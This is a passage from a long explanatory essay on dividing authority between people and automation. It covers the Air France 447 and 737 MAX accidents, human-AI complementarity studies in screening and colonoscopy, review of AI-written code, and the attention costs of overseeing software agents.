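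The stall warning was misleading. At very low speeds the computers treated the readings it relied on as invalid, so it stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose enough for the warning to return, as if he had made a mistake. Flying reports that the BEA recommended a review of how the warning works at very low airspeeds.

The guidance bars, which show a pilot where to steer, may also have misled him. On this aircraft they came back automatically as soon as two speeds agreed again, but in a mode that targets a certain rate of climb or descent rather than the original altitude. The aircraft was climbing by then, so following the bars could have kept the nose up. Investigators had to reconstruct what the bars showed because the flight recorder didn't store it, according to AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed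 Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012). The recorder didn't store the speed on the right-hand display either, so nobody knows exactly what the copilot was looking at. The BEA itself blamed his excessive first inputs on startle and emotional shock, as the Flight Safety Foundation reports.

The two side-sticks also created a conflict over authority between the pilots. The sticks weren't mechanically linked, so the copilots couldn't feel each other's inputs the way two people holding one wheel can. The computer added their inputs together unless one of them pressed a button to take priority.

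Mode confusion only partly explains the accident. One copilot had named the new control law within seconds, though nobody can tell whether the other understood that pulling back could now stall the aircraft. The accident is better described more broadly as a case of a crew with complete authority but too little of the information and training needed to use it.

### The French ruling of 2026

A French court has since taken much the same view. On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. Its list of faults, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), begins with the cockpit display. The court found that a general message about the origin of the failure, shown in the first seconds, would have allowed the crew to respond properly.

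The court also blamed Airbus for not introducing a stall recovery procedure before the accident, underrating the danger of failed probes, and being slow to inform airlines. Experts had testified that the crew could still have recovered the aircraft at 35,000 feet. The court faulted Air France for inadequate training and for failing to pass on what its crews had learned from similar incidents in 2008 and 2009.

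In the 2009 Paris-Rio crash, the pilots had the final say throughout the emergency, but the court placed the responsibility with the companies that designed the displays and trained the crew. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge as saying of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them". A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023 because it found mistakes but no proof that those mistakes had caused the crash.

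The ruling may not be final. Both companies said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026). Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) points out that the decision contradicts both the prosecutors' submissions and the acquittal.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On Air France 447 the automation handed over control, but on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft it kept acting against the pilots. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled close to a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS to make the MAX feel like the older models. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

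MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor was wrong, the software pushed the nose down for up to about ten seconds, even in level flight or a descent. Pilots could stop it by pressing the trim switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement.

The pilots formally had several ways to overrule the software:

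- They could pull on the column, but a fully deflected tail could overpower it. On earlier 737s, pulling back also stopped automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled this for MCAS.
- They could trim the nose back up with the switches on the column, as often as MCAS pushed it down.
- They could cut the electric power to the trim with two switches between the seats. That stopped MCAS for good, but they then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the tail.

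In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The crew cut the trim power and landed safely in Jakarta, but their written report didn't mention that they had done so. The next morning, on 29 October, another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault.

According to the Indonesian investigators, the second crew had a shaking control column that warned of a stall, and conflicting readings of speed and altitude. They could see and hear the trim wheel turning, but nothing in the cockpit identified MCAS. A message that the two sensors disagreed would have helped, but a software error had disabled it on most of these aircraft. The captain trimmed against MCAS more than 20 times and kept the aircraft flying. He then gave control to the first officer without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer's corrections were too short, and the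 aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

After that crash, Boeing reminded airlines of the cut-out procedure, and pilots learned that MCAS existed. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same kind of failure just after take-off. They cut the trim power, as the procedure required, but by then the nose was already trimmed well down. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept the crew from turning the trim wheel by hand. The flight data show electric trim working again a few minutes later. The pilots made two brief nose-up corrections, MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off with 157 people on board.

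US and French investigators later objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's performance, including the high thrust. The objection has some merit, since slowing down would have made the wheel easier to turn. But it also shows that the override depended on many conditions. The first Lion Air crew found the right switches in time, the second never found them, and the Ethiopian crew used them too late for the hand wheel to work.

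The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and acts only once each time the nose gets too high. It can never push further than the pilots can counter with the column alone. Boeing reduced the system's authority and left the pilots' formal authority much as it was.

In the main US criminal case, the government charged Boeing with conspiring to deceive the FAA about MCAS, not with causing the deaths. A federal judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request, under an agreement in which Boeing committed more than $1.1 billion to fines, compensation and safety work. The judge criticised the agreement but said he had no power to reject it. The case therefore offers little guidance on how to divide authority between pilots and software.

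### Limits that give way and limits that don't

Airbus has built hard limits into its airliners since the A320. In normal law, the pilot can't bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, stall it, or pull more than 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 g). On the Boeing 777 and 787, the controls get much heavier near the limit, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can go past it. The 737 MAX, an older design, has no such system of limits.

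The case for hard limits is strongest when a pilot has to act instantly. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the computer will raise the nose as far as it safely can. With soft limits, the pilot has to judge by feel how hard to pull, and a frightened pilot may pull too hard or too gently.

Boeing's approach allows for emergencies that the designers didn't foresee. The 747 that fell towards the Pacific in 1985 reached about 5 g as it recovered, twice the limit on an Airbus. The forces damaged the aircraft, but everyone on board survived. Nobody can say whether a gentler recovery would have worked, or whether hard limits would have prevented the fall.

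Hard limits also depend on accurate sensor readings. In October 2008, faulty readings made the computers of a Qantas A330 pitch its nose down twice near Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. When the captain pulled back on his stick during the first dive, the aircraft initially did not respond.

Designers have to decide what happens to a limit when sensors fail. They can keep it, as on the Qantas aircraft, though it may be based on false readings, or remove it, as on Air France 447, though the pilot may be relying on it. Comparing three sensors makes both problems rarer, but ice can block all three probes at once. The MAX's designers had less excuse, because the aircraft carried a second sensor that MCAS did not use.

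Accident statistics are unlikely to show which approach is better, because serious loss of control is rare and Airbus and Boeing aircraft differ in many other ways. The case for a hard limit is stronger when a danger develops in a second and the sensors are reliable. If the sensors are less reliable or the pilot has more time, a limit the pilot can override seems safer, provided the pilot can feel it.

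### Letting the division of work change

The autopilot on Air France 447 handed control to the pilots because it could no longer fly the plane. Adaptive automation shifts tasks between person and machine on purpose, to suit the operator's workload. *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control* (Sheridan, 2011) treats the authority to allocate tasks as separate from the level of automation. Some researchers call a system "adaptive" if the machine triggers the shift and "adaptable" if the person does.

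A person who triggers a change in automation knows it has happened and is less likely to be confused about the mode. But an overloaded person may be too busy to ask for help. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) describes experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which people under high stress worked more actively and felt more confident when they could change the automation themselves. When the machine changed it because their performance had slipped, some reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety. They may have felt that the machine was correcting them.

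Johnson also combined 35 studies that compared changeable automation of either kind with manual control or fixed automation. Positive figures mean that the changeable system did better:

| Outcome | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

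These benefits are small to medium on the usual scale. A difference of 0.35 means that about 64% of people with changeable automation would do better than the average person without it, if the scores follow a bell curve. The figures are approximate and probably rounded, since all three intervals have exactly the same width. The comparison also combines manual control with fixed automation, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from being able to change the automation and how much from having automation at all.

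In these studies, help triggered by the person's state worked best, and help triggered by poor performance worked least well. None of the studies measured whether people kept their manual skills over the long term.

An operator's workload is difficult to detect. Wilson explains in Hancock and colleagues that before software can estimate workload from brain, heart and eye signals, engineers have to train it on recordings of the same operator, or of similar people, in known states. He warns that help at the wrong time can interfere with the work and add to the load it was meant to reduce.

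Even a good detector of operator overload would often raise false alarms. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 50 minutes out of 1,000, and the detector is right 90% of the time in either state. It will flag 45 of the 50 overloaded minutes, but also 95 of the other 950, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be wrong. If the machine only offers help, the operator can decline it, but declining also takes attention.

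When a machine successfully helps an overloaded person, their workload drops, so they no longer appear to need help. If the machine uses the same workload threshold to take over a task and to return it, the task may go back and forth every few seconds. Designers can prevent this with two thresholds, a high one for taking the task and a lower one for giving it back.

In *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues use the same method in a prototype car that responds to the driver's grip. The driver does more of the steering with a tight grip and less with a loose one. If the driver lets go with both hands, the car takes over the driving entirely, provided the road is suitable. The separate thresholds keep the car from changing modes whenever the grip changes slightly, and a display shows the current mode by name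 and colour.

In this prototype, the driver has the main authority to change modes. The car may only reduce its own share of control, and only when it can't cope. If the driver presses the button for more manual control without holding the controls, the car warns them and delays the change. This protects against handing control to a driver who isn't ready to take it, but it works only while the car can still drive. Air France 447's autopilot could not have waited, because it had already lost the airspeed readings it needed to fly.

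## Whether a person and an AI system together outperform either alone

A person with the final say can correct a machine's mistakes, but can also overrule it when it is right. A hospital therefore can't assume that doctors using a diagnostic program will do better than the program alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls it augmentation when people, such as doctors, do better with an AI program than without it. For complementarity, the pair must outperform the better of the two alone. Augmentation is the right test if the law or medical ethics rules out leaving the decision to a machine. Otherwise, a pair that falls short of complementarity would get better results by leaving the work to its better member.

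### Knowing when the machine is wrong

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and a machine 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, they would on average score as follows:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 18 | 2 |

The person and the AI system give the same answer to 74 of 100 questions and disagree on 26. If the person always picked the right answer when they disagreed, the pair would score 98%, missing only the two questions that both got wrong.

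But people don't know which answer is right. Suppose the person sides with the machine in a fixed share q of the disagreements, whatever the question. The pair's accuracy is then

72% + 18%·q + 8%·(1 − q) = 80% + 10%·q

If the person sides with the machine half the time, the pair scores 85%. If the person always does, it scores 90%, the same as the machine alone. No fixed rate of siding with the machine can raise the score above 90%.

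To beat the machine, the person has to be more likely to overrule it when it is wrong. The accuracy then becomes

90% + 8%·a − 18%·b

- a is how often the person overrules the machine on the 8 questions where only the person was right.
- b is how often the person overrules it on the 18 questions where only the machine was right.

The pair beats the machine only if a is more than 2.25 times b. Someone who corrects four of the machine's errors gains four points, but loses them by overruling four of its correct answers. The condition gets harder to meet as the machine improves. If the machine were right 99% of the time, a would have to be almost 25 times b.

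The 98% ceiling assumes that the person's and the machine's errors are independent. Often they aren't, because some cases, such as a blurred X-ray, are hard for both. If the person also got all ten of the machine's errors wrong, even always choosing the better of their two answers would give only 90%. The limit on fixed rates holds whether or not the errors are independent, because it depends only on how accurate each is alone.

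### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which both outcomes occurred. People from the same pool used the same interface to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds in photographs, with an AI system that was right 73% of the time on each task.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

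On the hotel reviews, people scored 69% with the AI's help, which was better than their 55% alone but worse than the AI's 73%. The fixed-rate formula, 55% + 18%·q, gives 69% when q is about 0.78, so people would have scored the same by siding with the AI in a random 78% of disagreements. On the birds, people with the AI scored above 81%, the most possible at any fixed rate, so they must often have recognised when the AI was wrong.

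Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible for telling real reviews from fake ones, because people who score 55% are barely better than chance and so have little basis for judging the AI's answer.

### Two meta-analyses, two years apart

The 2024 meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did the same for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. The table gives standardised differences with 95% confidence intervals. Positive figures mean the pair did better.

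| Comparison | Older AI, 2024 | Generative AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair and person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair and the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.53 means that about 70% of people with AI do better than the average person without it. So AI usually helps people, but the average human-AI pair does worse than the better of the two working alone. The two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing. The lower figure for 2026 doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI, because the intervals overlap and a better AI system is harder to outperform.

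There is much less evidence on complementarity than on augmentation. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis, or about 9%, come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The other results can't show whether the person and the AI together did better or worse than the AI alone.

Choosing the better partner after seeing the scores also biases the comparison slightly against the pair, because that partner may have scored higher partly by luck. This bias is probably small when one partner is clearly better.

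Another weakness of the newer analysis is that AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They call this a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability.

The averages also hide large differences between experiments. In the 2024 analysis, pairs beat both partners when the person was better alone (0.46), as with the birds, and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better partner (−0.54), as with the hotel reviews. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) cites a laboratory experiment in which people working with a much better machine felt that they contributed too little, which may lead them to intervene more than necessary.

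Explanations gave mixed results. In the 2024 analysis, it made no significant difference whether the AI explained its answers. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. But an explanation may simply persuade people to follow the AI more often, which raises the pair's score without helping anyone recognise the AI's errors.

Dividing the task looks more promising than having both partners answer the same question. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect relative to the better partner was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a loss or a gain. In 2026, pairs that divided the work did significantly better on the same comparison than pairs that didn't (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features and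 call the results exploratory, so dividing the work is a good idea to test but not yet an established rule.

Creative work may also favour the pair. In a 2024 meta-analysis, the average effect size for the pair compared with the better partner alone was 0.19 on tasks such as writing text or making images, and −0.27 on decisions. The 0.19 was not significantly above zero, but the difference between the two effects was significant. This may be because a writer can keep the good paragraphs of a draft and replace the others, while someone answering a yes-or-no question has to accept or reject the whole answer.

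### A breast-screening trial that divided the work

Medicine has the best large test of dividing work between people and AI. In the Swedish breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram, or breast X-ray. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software first rated each examination for risk, then sent those rated low or intermediate to one radiologist and those rated high to two. It also gave the radiologists advice.

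*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, a difference of about one cancer for every 700 women. False alarms did not rise significantly, and the reading workload fell by 44.2%. If workload means the number of readings, about 12% of the women still had two readers.

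Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. A better sign of benefit is a fall in interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, often because the first round missed them. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support. That difference was not statistically significant, but the trial aimed only to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse. Together with the lower workload, this makes a strong case for the arrangement over two radiologists.

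The trial doesn't establish that a radiologist and AI together outperform either alone, because no women had their mammograms read by AI alone. A smaller Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer because it compared several ways of reading the same women's mammograms. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, while AI alone found 2% fewer. The radiologist with AI therefore found about 6% more than AI alone.

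That comparison favours the pair because a second reader who can flag extra cases will nearly always find some additional cancers, though usually with some additional false alarms. To show complementarity, the pair would have to find more cancers than AI alone with no more false alarms, or as many cancers with fewer false alarms.

It isn't clear whether radiologists or AI are better at detecting breast cancer alone. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of 16 studies. When radiologists read test sets for research, AI was more likely than they were to rate a random cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy breast (87%, compared with 81%). When researchers instead used the original readings from real screening programmes, AI and radiologists performed about equally.

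### Colonoscopists who got used to AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, but it can't move the camera, so researchers can't test whether a doctor and the software together outperform the software alone. They can only compare doctors' performance with and without it, and that comparison is unreliable if working with AI changes how doctors perform without it.

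In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill among doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the centres used the software on some days and not on others. The study covered 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, from about three months before AI was introduced to three months after.

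| Colonoscopies | Doctors found at least one adenoma in |
|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

After AI was introduced, the detection rate without it fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 1.6 to 10.5). A comparison limited to this later period would suggest that AI raised detection by 2.9 points. But detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than it had been before AI was introduced, though that difference was not significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that some randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them were already used to it when they worked without it.

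The result resembles Bainbridge's prediction that operators lose skills they no longer practise. But these doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. They may instead have searched less actively because they came to expect the software's markings. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI.

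There are also explanations that have nothing to do with AI:

- Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking.
- The patients differed between the two periods. They were slightly younger afterwards, which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex.
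- The highest rates may have been partly luck. The five women among the doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men went from 25.2% to the same 22.4%.

The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, but they are too rare for this to be very reassuring.

In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination rather than simply getting worse. They want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular practice without it. In a reply, three of the study's authors stressed that they had meant the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

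A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
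|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped only the inexperienced doctors, and neither group was significantly worse after it was removed. Ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill in the inexperienced group, since about 17 months passed on average between the first and last phases. This is less likely for the experienced doctors. Their odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower afterwards, and the confidence interval, from 24% lower to 12% higher, excludes a fall as large as the Polish study's 31%.

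The two studies are compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. A temporary loss would be less of a problem for a hospital that gives up the software than for one where it fails on an ordinary working day. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence on this kind of skill loss only in the Polish study. It seems to have missed the Norwegian trial, which considerably weakens the case for a general loss of skill.

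### Programmers and the changes nobody reads

A programmer who uses a software agent can approve its actions one by one, interrupt it, or wait and review the result. The clearest records come from review, because programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can examine before it becomes part of the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

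AI doesn't account for all of that. He et al. compared each developer with colleagues in the same month and estimate that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. Two methods that compare them only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI give average gains of just 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level.

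Reviewers could not keep up. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
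| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were about 310 a year later, so the number that no person reviewed rose from roughly 11 to roughly 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the change carefully and found it good, or may not have read it at all, and the records don't show which.

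Reviewers treated changes written with AI at least as carefully as other changes. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as written with AI were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to get through review. The main problem seems to have been the volume of changes.

Quality didn't visibly suffer either. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and bug fixes were no more common than new features in the two weeks after an AI-written change. The automated reviewers may have caught as much as people had, or people may never have caught many serious faults. Any damage may also take longer to appear, since these measures miss security holes and code that is hard to maintain. The study shows that developers at a company with unusually favourable conditions produced more with AI. It doesn't test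 whether developers and agents together outperform either alone, because the agents never worked without the developers.

Public projects show a similar pattern, with exceptions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source work by 224 organisations involved in AI. Another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI, and the median gap between these and pull requests with AI was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. But only about half of their work was reviewed in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

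*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports worse results. Most of the pull requests in its sample that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Newcomers and others who didn't own the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed for work done without AI, as one would expect, since a project has more reason to check a stranger's code.

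### How often long tasks need help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often people step in while an agent is working, which review rates don't show. The figures are self-reported and come from the company's own researchers. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the company left out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

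The 54% figure shows that people were still involved in much of this work, but not how much they added. Suppose researchers give agents 100 such tasks and 65 succeed, 35 of them with help. If all 35 would otherwise have failed, the help more than doubled the number of successes. If the researchers were only asking for a different file format, the agents might have completed all 65 alone. The figure would be 54% in either case. To tell these cases apart, OpenAI would have to let agents finish a random sample of tasks without help.

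The researchers also have limited time to watch the agents. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A researcher who spent all day watching agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour of the agents' work.

### What each kind of oversight costs

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps in two hours and one of them is a serious mistake. The times below are illustrative:

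| Oversight | Attention it takes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | 200 decisions of 10 seconds, or 33 minutes, one every 36 seconds | The person approves the bad step out of habit |
| Interrupting when needed | Two hours of watching, or a brief look every 10 minutes | The agent may act on a mistake for up to 10 minutes before anyone looks |
| Reviewing the result | 20 minutes in one sitting | The harm is already done, or the result hides it |

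Approving each step is the only one of these that can reliably stop a mistake before it happens, but it interrupts the person throughout the two hours. With four agents, the approvals would take 133 minutes, more than the 120 available. OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers run at least four agents at once.

Approving an agent's steps is also hard to do accurately. If 199 steps out of 200 are fine, then to block more bad steps than good ones, a person would have to be more than 199 times as likely to block the bad step as any given good one, which few people could manage. But blocking a good step may waste only a minute, while letting an agent delete the wrong database may waste ten hours. If the person catches the bad step half the time, approval saves five hours on average, in exchange for 33 minutes of attention and a minute for each good step blocked. Oversight can therefore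 be worth having even when the person and agent together are right less often than the agent alone.

Interrupting the agent takes less effort if the person only checks on it occasionally, but the person has to notice that something is wrong, and people supervising reliable machines are poor at this. Reviewing the result is easiest to fit into a working day. It suits code, because a bad change does little harm until someone accepts it, but it can't stop an email the agent has already sent.

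A programmer can approve only the steps that are hard to undo and review the rest at the end. If ten of the 200 steps are hard to undo, the approvals take less than two minutes, though someone has to identify the right ten in advance. He and his colleagues similarly recommend that companies decide beforehand which changes may skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

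## Why the middle is hard to predict and which studies would help

An engineer can calculate roughly how well a practised pilot will keep an aircraft on target before anyone has flown it. Nobody can do the same for a driver supervising a car or a programmer running four agents. The argument that this gap is real, and won't close by itself, has five premises:

1. People change their behaviour when a machine takes over part of a task, so engineers can't simply add a model of the person to a model of the machine.
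2. There are far more ways to divide a task than researchers can test one by one.
3. Serious failures are rare, and each person can be surprised for the first time only once.
4. Trust and skill change over months, while most experiments last about an hour.
5. People use automation mostly in easy conditions, which distorts the records of everyday use.

Some of these premises are stronger than others, and each calls for a different kind of study.

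### How people change when a machine helps

Traffic researchers use the term behavioural adaptation when a change to the road, the vehicle or the driver's job leads to behaviour that nobody intended. The drivers who sped up when a guiding wheel kept them in lane are an example. One explanation is risk compensation, in which people accept a certain amount of risk and offset part of any extra safety by driving faster or paying less attention. Adaptation can also make driving safer, for instance if a driver gets used to the gap that adaptive cruise control keeps and leaves the same gap when driving by hand.

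Janssen and colleagues argue that when part of a task is automated, people change their strategies for the whole task rather than doing the remaining work as before. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* reports interviews with sixty Australian drivers, who described weaker driving skills, a changed sense of risk, and less physical and mental involvement in driving. These are self-reports, and people may overlook a loss of skill or imagine one. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a review of 59 studies, found lower attention and situation awareness in Level 2 driving than in manual driving.

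Suppose people look away from the road 10% of the time when they drive by hand, and a new car that steers itself drifts out of its lane once every 1,000 miles. From these figures, engineers would expect the car to drift while the driver is looking away once every 10,000 miles. But if the car steers so well that the driver looks away 30% of the time, this will happen about once every 3,300 miles. The estimate is wrong even though both figures are correct, because the driver behaves differently in the new car.

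The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American expert committee's report on AI in military operations, makes the general claim that nobody can break a team's performance down into individual performances. The claim is weaker evidence than it sounds because it comes from research that defines a team by how much its members depend on each other.

There is also a good reply to the first premise, which is that adaptation alone doesn't make a system unpredictable. People adapt in manual control too, and the crossover model still predicts the result well because it treats the person and vehicle as a unit.

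People supervising automation are probably harder to predict than people steering by hand because they get less feedback on what they do. A person who steers by hand sees the effect of each correction almost at once, and the vehicle responds in the same way every time, so practised people settle on similar ways of steering. A supervisor who looks away usually sees no bad effect, perhaps for months, so different supervisors can settle into very different habits. Some machines also adjust to the person, so both keep changing. Researchers may still be able to model the pair, but they will need data on people and machines working together.

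Researchers would also have to test the model on tasks it wasn't built from. For example, drivers in a simulator could supervise cars that make a mistake every 10, 20 or 40 minutes, while researchers record how often the drivers look away and how many mistakes they miss. The researchers would then publish predictions for a car that makes a mistake every 80 minutes and has a different display, before testing anyone in it. A useful model would have to be more accurate than two simple guesses: that people behave as they do in manual driving, and that they behave like the average driver already tested.

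Standard tasks and measures would let one laboratory test its model on another's data. Hagenow and colleagues recommend such benchmarks for shared control and note that the few that exist mostly cover specialised areas, such as reaching for a target. A benchmark with simulated people would take few resources to run, but it would depend on assumptions about the very behaviour the model is supposed to predict.

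Some findings about human-automation pairs seem to carry over to new conditions. A National Academies committee describes experiments with "playbooks", in which an operator chooses from preset routines. Playbooks reduced operators' workload even in conditions the routines weren't designed for. But the committee warns that operators may also become less likely to notice failures.

### Eighty-one ways to divide a task

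If a designer can choose among three levels of automation for each of a task's four stages, from acquiring information to carrying out an action, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible profiles. Comparing every pair of profiles takes 3,240 comparisons. If each profile can also have any of four arrangements of authority, such as approval or veto, there are 324 designs and 52,326 comparisons.

Researchers need about 64 people per design to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between two designs. Testing all 81 profiles this way would take 5,184 people, even without varying the authority.

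Designers can fairly object that they don't need most of these comparisons. Some profiles make little sense, such as one in which the car decides when to brake but relies on the driver to measure the distance to the car ahead. A company developing a product usually chooses between only two or three packages, which it can test directly.

Comparing a complete automation package with a simpler one works well for evaluating a single product. But the company will want to use the result for its next product, and for that it has to know which feature made the difference. If one package automates more stages, automates them more fully and gives the driver less authority, the comparison can't separate the effects of those three changes.

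Factorial experiments can separate the effects of several design features because they vary each feature independently. Suppose researchers test a low and a high level of automation at each of the four stages, and a safety limit that the person either can or can't override. That makes 2⁵, or 32, designs. With four people assigned to each design, the experiment needs 128 people. For each feature, 64 people use one version and 64 use the other, so everyone's results help to estimate all five effects.

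The experiment can also show whether one feature changes the effect of another, for example whether a hard limit does more harm when the machine also selects the action. Measuring such an interaction as precisely as the effect of a single feature takes about four times as many people, or 512 here. Given the first premise, interactions are likely to matter, so researchers shouldn't leave them out to save money.

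However, researchers cannot tell whether a middle level is best by testing only two levels per stage. They could use the large experiment to identify the two stages that matter most, then test three levels of each in a second experiment with nine designs.

A 2004 study by Kaber and Endsley, cited by the National Academies, is a precedent for varying features separately. It varied the level of automation and the share of time the automation was on. The level mainly affected situation awareness, and the share of time mainly affected workload. If the study had only raised both together, it could not have shown which change caused which effect.

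Even a large factorial experiment can miss important details. Two systems with the same profile may have quite different displays, and in the experiment with coloured boxes the queue seems to have mattered more than the level of automation.

### Three thousand first surprises

After a car fails without warning, its driver will probably watch it more closely. Researchers studying how unsuspecting people respond can therefore use only the first failure each person experiences.

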